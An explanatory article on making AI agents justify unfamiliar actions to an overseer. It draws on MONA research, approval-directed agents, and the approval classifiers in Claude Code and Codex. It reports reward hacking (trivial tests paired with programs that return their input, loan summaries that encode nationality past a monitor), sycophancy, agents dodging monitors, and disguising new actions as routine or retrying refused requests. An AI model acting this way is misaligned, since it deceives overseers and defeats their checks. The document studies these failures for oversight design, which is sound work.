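# Requiring AI agents to justify unfamiliar actions before approval

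## Why unfamiliar actions are hard to approve

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions such as writing files, running code, sending messages or placing orders. The overseer is the person, the model or both together that scores each action the agent proposes, and approval is the score it gives before anyone has seen the consequences. For most actions, the overseer can rely on what it knows and on similar past cases. An action is unfamiliar if the overseer cannot predict its value this way. One proposal is to require the agent to give its reasons for expecting an unfamiliar action to turn out well, and to have the overseer base its approval on those reasons. This proposal comes from research on training agents by reward, where the difficulty it addresses is easiest to see.

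### Training by reward and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function may be a rule in code, a human rating, or a second model that imitates human ratings. Each of these only approximates what the designer wants, and in tasks as open-ended as conversation or computer use, each will score some behaviour differently than the designer would.

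*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Sycophancy is a mild and common case. Human raters tend to give good marks to answers that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on those marks learns to tell users what they would like to hear.

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after someone notices the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer earns reward. This fails when nobody notices. It can also backfire, because an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

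The paper divides reward hacking into two kinds. It counts a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. In *single-step* reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were both needed for the total reward, with neither enough alone. A coding agent that copies a test's expected answers into its program hacks in a single step. An agent that first writes tests almost any program would pass, then writes a worthless program that passes them, is multi-step hacking because it needs both steps.

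Bad behavior spread over several steps is usually harder to catch than a single bad action. There are more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can damage the tools the overseer will use to judge a later one. A long sequence can also lead to situations no human has seen, where raters have little basis for judgment. In the *MONA* blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume both that single actions are easier to catch and that they have less scope to do harm. Both assumptions depend on how much the designer lets the agent do in one step. An overseer can easily judge a button click, but not a step that involves writing and deploying ten thousand lines of code. The designer therefore has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

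### Approval as a source of foresight

An agent that ignored the future would seldom hack over several steps, but it would also be of little use, since most worthwhile tasks require preparation. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways training can supply foresight. With "foresight-via-optimization", the algorithm credits each action with the rewards that followed it, so the agent discovers for itself which preparations lead to reward. With "foresight-via-reward", the overseer who sets the reward looks ahead and gives more to actions that seem useful for later. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from foresight-via-optimization, but foresight-via-reward is easier to control because a preparation earns credit only if the overseer predicted that it would help.

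The idea of replacing an agent's goal with an overseer's judgement goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". At each decision, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if the overseer is mistaken. Christiano accepted that an action would go ahead only if it looked good to both agent and overseer, so the less able of the two would limit what the agent could do. He hoped that its failures would be milder in return. If a tired overseer rates actions superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers and hide the fact. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*,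 a later reassessment, gives an example of what Christiano expected: such agents would not lie to their supervisors, because their supervisors would not want them to.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns this idea into a training method, which Farquhar and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what each action gets credit for. Write $s_i$ for the agent's situation at step $i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards the action $a$ that maximises

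$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected sum of all the rewards the agent will collect afterwards, from the next step to the last step $T$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the second term and puts a forecast in its place. The agent now learns to pick the action that maximises

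$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward for the action, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because it covers only one step, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers later steps. The formula excludes the rewards that the agent later receives. If an action sets up a trick three steps later that the overseer did not foresee, the action earns nothing for the trick.

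This holds only if the overseer scores an action without waiting to see its outcome. The overseer may consult a model of human preferences, run a prediction market or commission a research project, but once its score depends on the action's real consequences, it in effect restores the term missing from the formula. Simulated outcomes can have the same effect. In a companion experiment on loan decisions, hacking returned when approval came from playing the episode out with a frozen model.

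Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if controlling it could get the agent more of what training rewards. When an ordinary agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one only on the state, the instantaneous reward and the approval at step $i$. The proof uses a causal diagram in which arrows lead from the action through later states to later rewards, which do not count in MONA. The theorem covers only what training encourages, so an agent may still happen on a long hack in which every step looks good, or pursue goals it acquired elsewhere. By design, the agent also still gains by raising $r^A$, which it can do either by choosing an action that will turn out well or by persuading the overseer that an action will.

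Such an agent's capability depends on the forecasts. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA produces an optimal agent. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that some human expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results measure success by the reward function, so they are reassuring only when the reward function is trustworthy.

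### The Test-driven Development experiment

The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues call Test-driven Development. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a small programming problem in plain English. In its first turn it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and in its second it writes the program. A separate, fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the problem. The agent is then rewarded according to how many of its own tests the program passes, with a small penalty for length. The experiment imitates a situation in which an overseer depends on the agent for part of the evaluation and cannot fully check that part.

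The team cleaned a public collection of problems and extended it to 1,149, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty reliable tests, hidden from the agent, that measured how good its programs really were. Gemini already wrote such programs well, so the team left room for improvement by prompting it to act as a bad programmer. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with ten random seeds each and the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, passed the second turn's reward back to the agent's own tests that made it possible.

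Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests already differed. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and a string of spaces. After about 500 steps the ordinary agent was hacking outright. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function for the same problem. Later in training the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

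Farquhar and colleagues plot observed reward and performance on held-out tests over training, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The ordinary agent earned more observed reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did poorly on the held-out tests and the MONA agent's did much better, so anyone who had seen only the observed reward would have picked the wrong agent.

The reward weights create a strong pull towards easy tests under ordinary reinforcement learning. Ten copies of a trivial test are all valid and correct, so they score about as well in the first turn as ten demanding tests. The tests also get credit for the program's success, and the program's reward carries ten times the weight of the tests' reward. MONA removes this pull, but no part of its reward favoured broad tests, so the breadth of the MONA agent's tests presumably came from habits the model had before training.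 MONA also had no effect on single-step hacking. In some runs the agent wrote programs that listed the test inputs one by one with their expected outputs, and only the length penalty removed the benefit of doing so.

This is good evidence that how credit is routed can cause multi-step hacking, because everything else stayed the same across twenty runs. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the episodes had two steps, the designers had built the blind spot into the scoring, and nobody asked the agent to explain its tests.

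### Later work on MONA

Independent work on the method has been modest so far. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) revisited a different experiment from the original paper, set in a toy world on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect the reward twice. Using the original team's released data, Heath confirmed that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5% and MONA with 0%, and that the MONA agent did what its designers intended in 99.9% of cases.

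Those figures assume a perfect overseer, whose approval the team computed from a policy that solves the task correctly. Heath replaced it with one that had to learn from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns against reading this as proof of safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, and mostly used a single seed. Still, the reproduction suggests that the hard part is building an overseer whose forecasts are good enough to learn from, since removing the later rewards takes only a few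 lines of code. The original team will not be building one soon, as one member wrote in the discussion below Farquhar and colleagues' post that the core team had moved on to other work.

### Move 37 and the overseer's choice

Good forecasts are hardest to make when the agent knows more than the overseer. The best-known example is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program that DeepMind had trained partly by reinforcement learning, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win (Google DeepMind, 2026).

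After the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. The figure measures how unusual a move is and does not show whether it is good. Experience with the program did not always make a move's quality clear either. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. By then the commentators had watched the program for four games, and Move 37 had given them reason not to judge too quickly.

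In Go, the uncertainty does no lasting damage. The rules determine who has won, so a program that learns from wins and losses has an accurate reward, and a strange move that keeps winning is a good move. Outside games, there is no such guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when an agent scores highly for an action its overseer cannot follow, there are two explanations. The agent may have found a good strategy that people had overlooked, or the strategy may be bad, and the scoring rule gives it too high a score because the action is so unlike anything the rule was made for. Farquhar and colleagues do not expect human overseers, in general, to be able to tell which explanation is right, or even to notice that they need to ask.

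The cautious response to an action like this is to refuse it. Approval by unaided forecast in effect does the same, since an overseer who sees no benefit in an action gives it a low score. But this also excludes every good action that the overseer would not have thought of. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and supports the design with physics that nobody can follow. He says that rejecting all such proposals would rule out many of the things the AI could do.

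The overseer can instead approve an action without understanding it and see what happens. This may be sensible if the action uses few resources and can be undone. Other actions may do harm before anyone can assess it, and if the measure of success is flawed, a good result by that measure is no evidence that the approval was right. In training, blind approval also gives up the protection MONA offers, which depends on the overseer rewarding only benefits it foresaw, not ones it merely hopes for.

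The remaining option is to ask the agent why the action will lead to a good result. The agent may be the only one who knows, and following a plan that someone has laid out is often easier than inventing it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one way an agent could go beyond what people would do by themselves, since it could devise a new strategy and explain why it would work. They allow for such explanations but warn that these can make single-step reward hacking more likely. A MONA agent already gains by making its action look good to the overseer, and an explanation gives it another way to do so, whether or not the action is good.

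## What the agent submits and what the overseer scores

Suppose an AI agent runs the refrigeration of a frozen-food warehouse. The food must stay below −18 °C, and for years the compressors have kept the air at about −20 °C day and night. One evening the agent proposes to cool the warehouse to −26 °C overnight and switch the compressors off from one to six every afternoon. The manager who has to approve this has only known compressors to stop on a hot afternoon because they had broken down. But the plan may be good, because electricity costs less at night and thousands of tonnes of frozen food warm up slowly. The warehouse could do most of its cooling at night and leave the compressors off while electricity is expensive. The manager cannot see this reasoning in a list of temperature settings.

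### Three ways to use an explanation

In the scheme, an agent in situation $s$ submits an action $a$ together with a justification $e$, its reasons for expecting the action to pay off. The overseer returns a score before anyone carries the action out. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations whether approval comes from a human, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but they leave open how the explanation should enter the score. If $Q$ is the overseer's rating of an explanation and $V$ its estimate of an action's value, the overseer can set approval to

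$$Q(s, e), \qquad V(s, a \mid e) \qquad \text{or} \qquad V(s, a).$$

With $Q(s, e)$, the overseer scores the explanation itself, which gives the agent a reason to make its plans understandable. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggested encouraging this by telling human raters to score many steps they can follow above one leap they can't, even if the leap is correct. The weakness is that the action affects the score only through its description. A well-argued case for a bad plan earns full marks, and so does a clear explanation of a plan that the submitted settings don't carry out.

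With $V(s, a \mid e)$, the overseer scores the action after reading the explanation. The explanation affects the score only by changing what the manager expects of the plan. It can lower the score as well as raise it, for instance by revealing that the agent has overlooked the −18 °C limit. This version fits MONA's definition of approval as an estimate of future value, but the agent still benefits from any sentence that raises the estimate, true or false.

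With $V(s, a)$, the agent must supply an explanation or its request lapses, but whoever scores the action never reads the explanation, which goes into a log or to someone else. This removes any reward for writing persuasively or accurately, and the manager still sees the same puzzling list of temperatures.

Anthropic withholds explanations in this way from the classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent. The classifier is a second model that decides whether risky actions go ahead in "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or the descriptions attached to its commands. This is meant to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on a set of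 52 actions that had overstepped what users wanted. That is a small sample, and because the test added both kinds of text at once, it does not isolate the effect of explanations. The classifier's task is also easier than the manager's. A command and a user's request are often enough to show that an action is dangerous or unauthorised, but they seldom show whether an unusual plan will succeed.

As a compromise, a designer might let the overseer read the explanation but train only the agent's choice of actions, not its writing. This would solve only part of the problem, because the agent would still learn to prefer actions that sound good to the overseer when explained in its usual style.

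The estimate $V$ also depends on who the overseer assumes will take the later steps. In the safest method on Farquhar and colleagues' list, overseers approve an action if it would help them finish the task themselves. A manager who would never switch off the compressors would get only a bigger bill from a store at −26 °C. Farquhar and colleagues think this method is probably too conservative, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. They expect that the overseer should often estimate an action's value assuming the agent will continue. The manager then has to know what the agent intends to do in the afternoon, which the agent can state in its justification.

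### Reward in training, gate at deployment

In training, the score is a reward, so the agent learns to use whatever wording raises it, including wording that scores well only because the overseer misjudges it. At deployment, the score can serve as a gate that lets an action go ahead if the score is high enough, without changing the agent. Errors in a reward may partly cancel out over many examples, but one wrong approval at a gate can be enough to let a warehouse of frozen goods thaw.

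A gate can still push an agent towards explanations that win approval if the agent may reword a refused request and try again. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They note that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate agent. Codex and Claude Code also limit the number of attempts. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A gate can also become a reward if the developer later trains the agent on the sessions in which it won approval.

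Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* uses the score mainly for training. The agent carries out most of its actions without review. A small random share goes forward for possible review by a human operator, who can use AI assistants to help judge the proposal. Training pushes the agent towards actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. In the cold store, the manager might read one justification in a hundred and rely on the agent's training for the rest.

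### When to demand a justification

Demanding reasons for every action would exhaust the overseer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people at work may be more careful, but the decline within sessions is a reason to ask less often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

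The overseer could ask for a justification only when it has low confidence in its estimate. This comes closest to the definition of an unfamiliar action, but it works only if the overseer's confidence matches its accuracy. The manager might feel certain that switching off compressors in July is a serious mistake, and refuse without asking. A less experienced manager might feel certain that colder is always safer for frozen food, and approve the overcooling without learning of the shutdown.

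The overseer could also have several evaluators score the action separately and demand a justification when their scores differ widely. This helps when one evaluator knows something the others do not. It doesn't catch errors they share, and models trained on similar data are likely to share many. For example, ten copies of a model that has never come across precooling may all judge that the plan wastes electricity.

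The system could also measure how far an action is from past cases, but the result depends on which features it compares. A setting of −26 °C is six degrees below anything the store has tried, but if the system compares only types of command, it is another routine change of setting. A new action can also consist entirely of old ones. The agent could lower the temperature by a degree an hour, as it has often done before, and enter the afternoon shutdown as a defrosting cycle, for which compressors routinely stop. If having to justify an action delays the agent or risks a refusal, training rewards it for making new actions look routine in this way, whether or not anyone intended that.

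To counter such disguises, Claude Code's classifier is instructed to treat a chain of commands as a single action and, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, to judge what the script does. It still let through 17% of the 52 overstepping actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

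High stakes are a more common trigger. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) gives the examples of a transaction above a certain value and a decision that seriously affects someone, such as firing them. Such a rule needs a list of dangerous actions, and the list may have gaps. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related practice, in which an agent that manages a data centre may act freely within set safety limits. They point out that this works where people already know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given result. Thresholds also miss harm that accumulates. A rule that covers compressor shutdowns of more than an hour would not catch five shutdowns of fifty-five minutes.

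Codex actions are reviewed only when they would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or send a request that looks benign. Users also change which actions need approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let the agent run interpreters such as Python without asking, which in practice allows almost anything.

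Random selection, as in Christiano's procedure, is the only trigger here that an agent cannot avoid by changing how an action looks. It works well as a supplement in training, where the agent faces the same kind of choice many times, but it offers little protection against a single action that ruins the stock.

### What counts as a justification

The agent writes a justification for a reader, to support a proposal it has already formed. A chain of thought is the text a language model generates while working towards an answer, so it may shape the choice. Either text may leave out what led to the decision.

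The loan experiment in Farquhar and colleagues' paper shows how reasonable such a text can look. The agent first summarised a loan application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh woman with an income of 61,468 dollars and expenses of 61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English woman, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Both summaries list sensible factors but omit nationality, the factor that mattered.

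A report written after the action comes too late to be a justification. It may help with the next decision, but in MONA training the overseer must not use it to revise the score. A reply in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post recommends a small exception for agents that operate computers, letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes.

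A justification cites evidence and draws conclusions from it, and the overseer can check each separately. Evidence is information the overseer could use even if it did not trust the agent, such as the electricity tariff or last summer's temperature logs. If the agent submitted its claims in a fixed format, a server could check some of them automatically. Claude Code's classifier does not see the output of the agent's tools, so it has to judge actions without that evidence. If the agent proposes to cancel a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because attackers can plant instructions in tool output.

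### What a usable justification contains

A justification that only praises the plan gives the manager nothing to work with. A usable one for the cold store might contain the following, with figures invented for the example:

- Predicted effect: the monthly electricity bill falls by about 12%, although consumption rises by about 3%, and no food gets warmer than −19 °C.
- Mechanism: power costs a third as much at night as in the afternoon. With the compressors off, the store warms by just over a degree an hour, so it climbs from −26 °C to about −20 °C in five hours. Consumption rises because a colder store draws in more heat and the compressors run less efficiently.
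- Alternatives rejected: switching off without precooling would break the −18 °C limit within two hours, and a shorter shutdown would miss some of the most expensive hours.
- What could go wrong: pallets near the loading doors may warm faster than the average, and a compressor may fail to restart at six.
- What would show it false: in a one-hour trial shutdown, a sensor near the doors rises by more than two degrees.

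The agent states the predicted effect in advance, so the manager can later compare it with the bill. The mechanism breaks the forecast into parts, so someone who knows nothing about precooling can still look up the tariff or ask an engineer about the rate of warming. The manager can use the rejected alternatives to judge whether a simpler plan would work nearly as well, and the list of risks to decide where to put a sensor. If the list omits a serious risk, the manager has reason to doubt the rest of what the agent submitted.

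The last item, a trial, matters most for an unfamiliar action because it can put much less at risk than the full plan. The manager can approve the trial separately and use its result when deciding whether to approve the full plan. This does not break MONA's rule against using an action's consequences to score that same action.

### Christiano's three requirements

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano names three conditions for an agent to learn good behaviour from this kind of approval: explicability, efficacy and soundness. He presents them as hopes.

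Explicability means that the agent is nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them, and that its explanations are rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. A stricter form requires that the agent can learn to behave well from feedback on the quality of its explanations alone. Christiano calls this a tall order, and notes that training an agent on how well it flies a drone is much easier than building a system that can explain why a motor command is right at a given moment. The cold-store plan is easier to explain because it rests on a few physical facts. An agent that adjusted forty valves every second would be closer to the drone example.

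Efficacy requires that a human, helped by other approval-directed agents, be able to judge a proposal as if the human were as intelligent as those agents. The human must also learn to do this without any outside signal of which explanations were right. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that to judge an action well enough, the overseer must know everything the agent knows "and nothing more". If an agent must choose between two boxes and has no idea which one holds a diamond, the overseer does not need to know either, because no score could steer the agent to the right box. Similarly, the manager need not know next week's weather if the agent does not, but must know the tariff if the plan depends on it.

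Soundness means that the agent cannot learn to win approval by undermining the evaluation, such as by finding useless actions that no critic can fault, or proposals that impair the operator's judgement as soon as the operator looks at them. Running the evaluation shows which attacks succeed, and the operator can then correct for them, but this doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. A rebuttal may undo a deception, but it cannot undo a threat or an attack on the operator's computer that registers approval before anyone consults a critic. Christiano earlier proposed screening the agents' messages with a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because the agents might in effect communicate with the filter, so its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing.

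Christiano admits that soundness and explicability are not fully distinct, because training the agent to explain itself well will not make it behave well if it can earn approval by other means. He also notes that explicability and efficacy hold trivially when the overseer can let the agent try and then score the result. Explanations become necessary when the overseer cannot tell whether a task has succeeded, when the task takes very long, or when a trial would let the agent interfere with the evaluation. In the cold store, the overseer can tell from the bill within a month whether the plan saves money, but might not notice damage to food near the doors until customers complain.

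### Testing whether the human understands

Christiano relies on AI assistants to improve the overseer's judgement, whereas Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants the agent seeking approval to explain its action to the overseer. Schulman expects strong economic pressure to let AI systems run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, because they would decide faster and cost less to manage than people. He proposes a "leash" that the model enforces on itself by asking a human before any consequential action. The human must understand the rationale, costs and benefits rather than just click "OK". The agent might have to teach the necessary background first, and might even give the human a quiz.

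A quiz would catch a manager who approves the cold-store plan without reading it, but it would not catch a false claim in the plan. If the agent wrote that the store warms by one degree an hour when the true figure is three, a manager who repeats the agent's figure will still pass. An agent that writes the quiz could also leave out questions that would expose a weak point. Both problems are reasons for someone other than the agent to write questions.

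Schulman called the idea deeply flawed and expected heavy pressure to abandon it because it slows everything down. Schulman's most serious objection was that once regulators can require human approval, every profession has a reason to lobby for it. Schulman compared this to New York's subway, which still employs conductors because their union lobbied for them.

### What coding agents attach to their requests

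Coding agents already send many approval requests, but they attach much less than a justification. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the user sees the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and a note that it requires approval. The description covers what the command does but not why it is worth running. The user can add a comment when answering, and if the answer is no, the agent receives the comment as the reason. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, so the classifier decides in the user's place. It does not receive even the description.

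OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents an interface in which a request to run a command or change a file can include an optional "reason". Codex's instructions, visible in the code change *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak (#10598)*, tell it to fill a "justification" field with a short question to the user, such as whether to download and install a project's dependencies. Cunningham's change to the automatic reviewer, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, keeps this text in the structured description of the action and stops Codex from repeating it as free text when it retries a request.

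The Codex reviewer therefore scores an action after reading what the agent wrote about it. It also sees the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks, but OpenAI does not give it the agent's hidden reasoning. A one-line question is enough for the reviewer to decide whether an action is safe and whether the user wanted it. But the cold-store manager could not judge the afternoon shutdown from "Do you want to switch off the compressors at one o'clock?"

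## What asking for reasons gains and what it excludes

The manager needs more than a one-line question, but a longer answer helps only under certain conditions. The argument for demanding a justification has four premises:

1. Some good actions are ones the overseer would not have invented.
2. Judging a plan is easier than producing one.
3. The agent can put its reasons in a form the overseer can follow.
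4. An overseer who follows the reasons scores actions more accurately.

If all four are true, the overseer can approve good actions it would otherwise refuse, without approving many more bad ones. Each is true of some kinds of work and doubtful for others.

### Actions the overseer would not have invented

Even an overseer that knows the task well will fail to think of some good actions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well a language model recognises acceptable answers with how well it lists them in advance, and finds that the lists leave some out. Reference answers for question-answering tests are also incomplete, so exact-match marking counts some correct answers as wrong. An overseer that approved only actions it had already thought of would likewise reject some good ones, most often in tasks with many good solutions.

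The agent may not propose the useful actions its overseer would miss. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post listed three things a MONA agent might learn to propose: actions the overseer would have picked anyway, actions that look impressive but achieve nothing, or clever and useful actions the overseer would have missed. Only the last makes it worth training a separate agent, so the commenter suggested comparing MONA with an overseer that chooses the actions itself.

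One of the post's authors replied that the agents' true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments. If the agent and overseer start as the same model, this means the agent came to act better than the overseer would have. But the author conceded that part of the reward came from running the code and checking the loan decisions, and that only the agent was told to program badly. The improvement may therefore come more from those checks, or from the agent's poor start, than from the overseer's judgement.

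### Judging a plan and producing one

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument that judging a solution is easier than producing one, which is that only the producer has to search a vast space of possibilities. Anyone who can judge solutions can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each, so the only difference is the effort of the search. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether that search can always be avoided. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah gives the same reason for expecting approval to make an agent more capable, writing that evaluation is "often easier / cheaper than generation".

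Checking a plan is not always easier than producing it. P versus NP is about problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a timetable without clashes, but many plans take longer to check. A player may have to consider every reply to confirm that a chess move wins, and the manager has to forecast a whole summer to confirm that a cooling schedule saves money. A justification can help by giving the overseer something quicker to check than all of the plan's consequences, such as the electricity tariff or the rate at which the store warms. If the agent can't offer anything of this kind, judging the plan may take as much work as producing it.

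In mathematics, language models have scored higher at judging steps than at getting them right. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of three models' answers to very hard problems, and each model then checked its own answers. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A model that accepted every step would have equal scores on the two measures, so a higher judging score shows that the model caught some of its errors, but it may still have missed many.

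Outside mathematics, code and games, the overseer usually has no exact check. Its judgement is approximate, so choosing by it raises the average quality without guaranteeing any single choice. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) works out how much an approximate judge can gain. Suppose a judge picks the candidate it rates highest out of $N$, and its ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The expected gain over an average candidate, in standard deviations, is

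$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_N],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\max_N]$ is what a perfect judge would gain by always picking the best. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. Even a mediocre overseer therefore benefits from an agent with many ideas.

Unlike an agent in training, the candidates in this simulation did not adapt to the judge. The paper argues that human raters, learned reward models and language-model judges all fail under enough optimisation, and that judges which withstand it and need few resources exist only where a proof checker, a running program or the rules of a game can decide. Responding to a similar worry, a commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post thought it was easier to win undeserved approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. That is a good argument for judging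 small steps, but it does not show that the judge will withstand optimisation.

Another commenter sorted tasks by how hard good ideas are to evaluate. If a good idea is obvious once someone proposes it, MONA might do as well as the best ordinary reinforcement learning. If evaluating the idea is hard but still easier than coming up with it, the agent may become too sycophantic. If evaluating it is harder than coming up with it, the agent is no help, because the overseer is in effect working alone. An unfamiliar action is never obvious at first, since the overseer can't predict the action's value from what it already knows. Asking the agent to explain is meant to make some of these actions obvious.

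### How reasons widen what the overseer can approve

How many actions an explanation lets an overseer approve depends on who the overseer assumes will finish the task. Under the most cautious rule that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers assume they will finish it themselves. Under the rule the researchers expect to be right more often, overseers assume the agent will finish it, and they need only see why the action is useful. This second rule allows more actions, because people can understand many plans they could not carry out.

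A justification adds to these actions by giving the overseer missing information, such as the night tariff or the agent's plan for the afternoon. Under the cautious rule, the explanation helps only if the manager could then run the plan without the agent. The manager could do so if the plan required two setting changes a day, but not if it required adjusting forty valves every second. Even then, the manager might understand why the valves need adjusting and approve the agent's plan to adjust them.

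The agent's statement of what it will do later does not bind it. MONA rewards each step separately, so an agent that cools the store tonight gains nothing tomorrow by following its stated plan. It will stop the compressors if that is then the proposal most likely to win approval. An overseer who approves the first step is therefore partly predicting their own later decisions. This is manageable if the same overseer sees the history and remembers why the store is so cold, but risky if a different person is on duty the next afternoon.

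Farquhar and colleagues also consider using a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, to forecast an action's value. This could let through even more actions, but the overseer might approve things it does not understand. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that the summary's tone gave away the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. They would not have to mention that the agent would earn it in a way nobody wanted.

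### Reasons that fit into words

An agent can know that something is good without knowing why. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of readers who recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but cannot explain it. Reinforcement learning can leave an agent in a similar position, because it strengthens behaviour that works whether or not the agent can explain it. If such an agent has to give reasons, it may produce plausible ones that had nothing to do with its choice.

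The requirement gives the agent an incentive to learn to explain its proposals. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, one participant imagined a weak overseer that could ask a stronger agent follow-up questions, and expected the agent to learn to answer them in advance in its proposals. Another pointed out that if the overseer also rewards ideas it can't understand, the agent will offer "incomprehensible ideas full of impressive sounding nonsense", because working ideas take more effort and score no better. The incentive to explain clearly therefore depends on the overseer's willingness to reject proposals it can't understand.

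### When reading the reasons improves the score

Reasons can make an overseer more generous without making it more accurate. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are good, $G$ the benefit of carrying out a good one and $L$ the loss from carrying out a bad one. Suppose that reading justifications raises the overseer's approval rate by $\Delta_g$ for good proposals and by $\Delta_b$ for bad ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, reading them pays if

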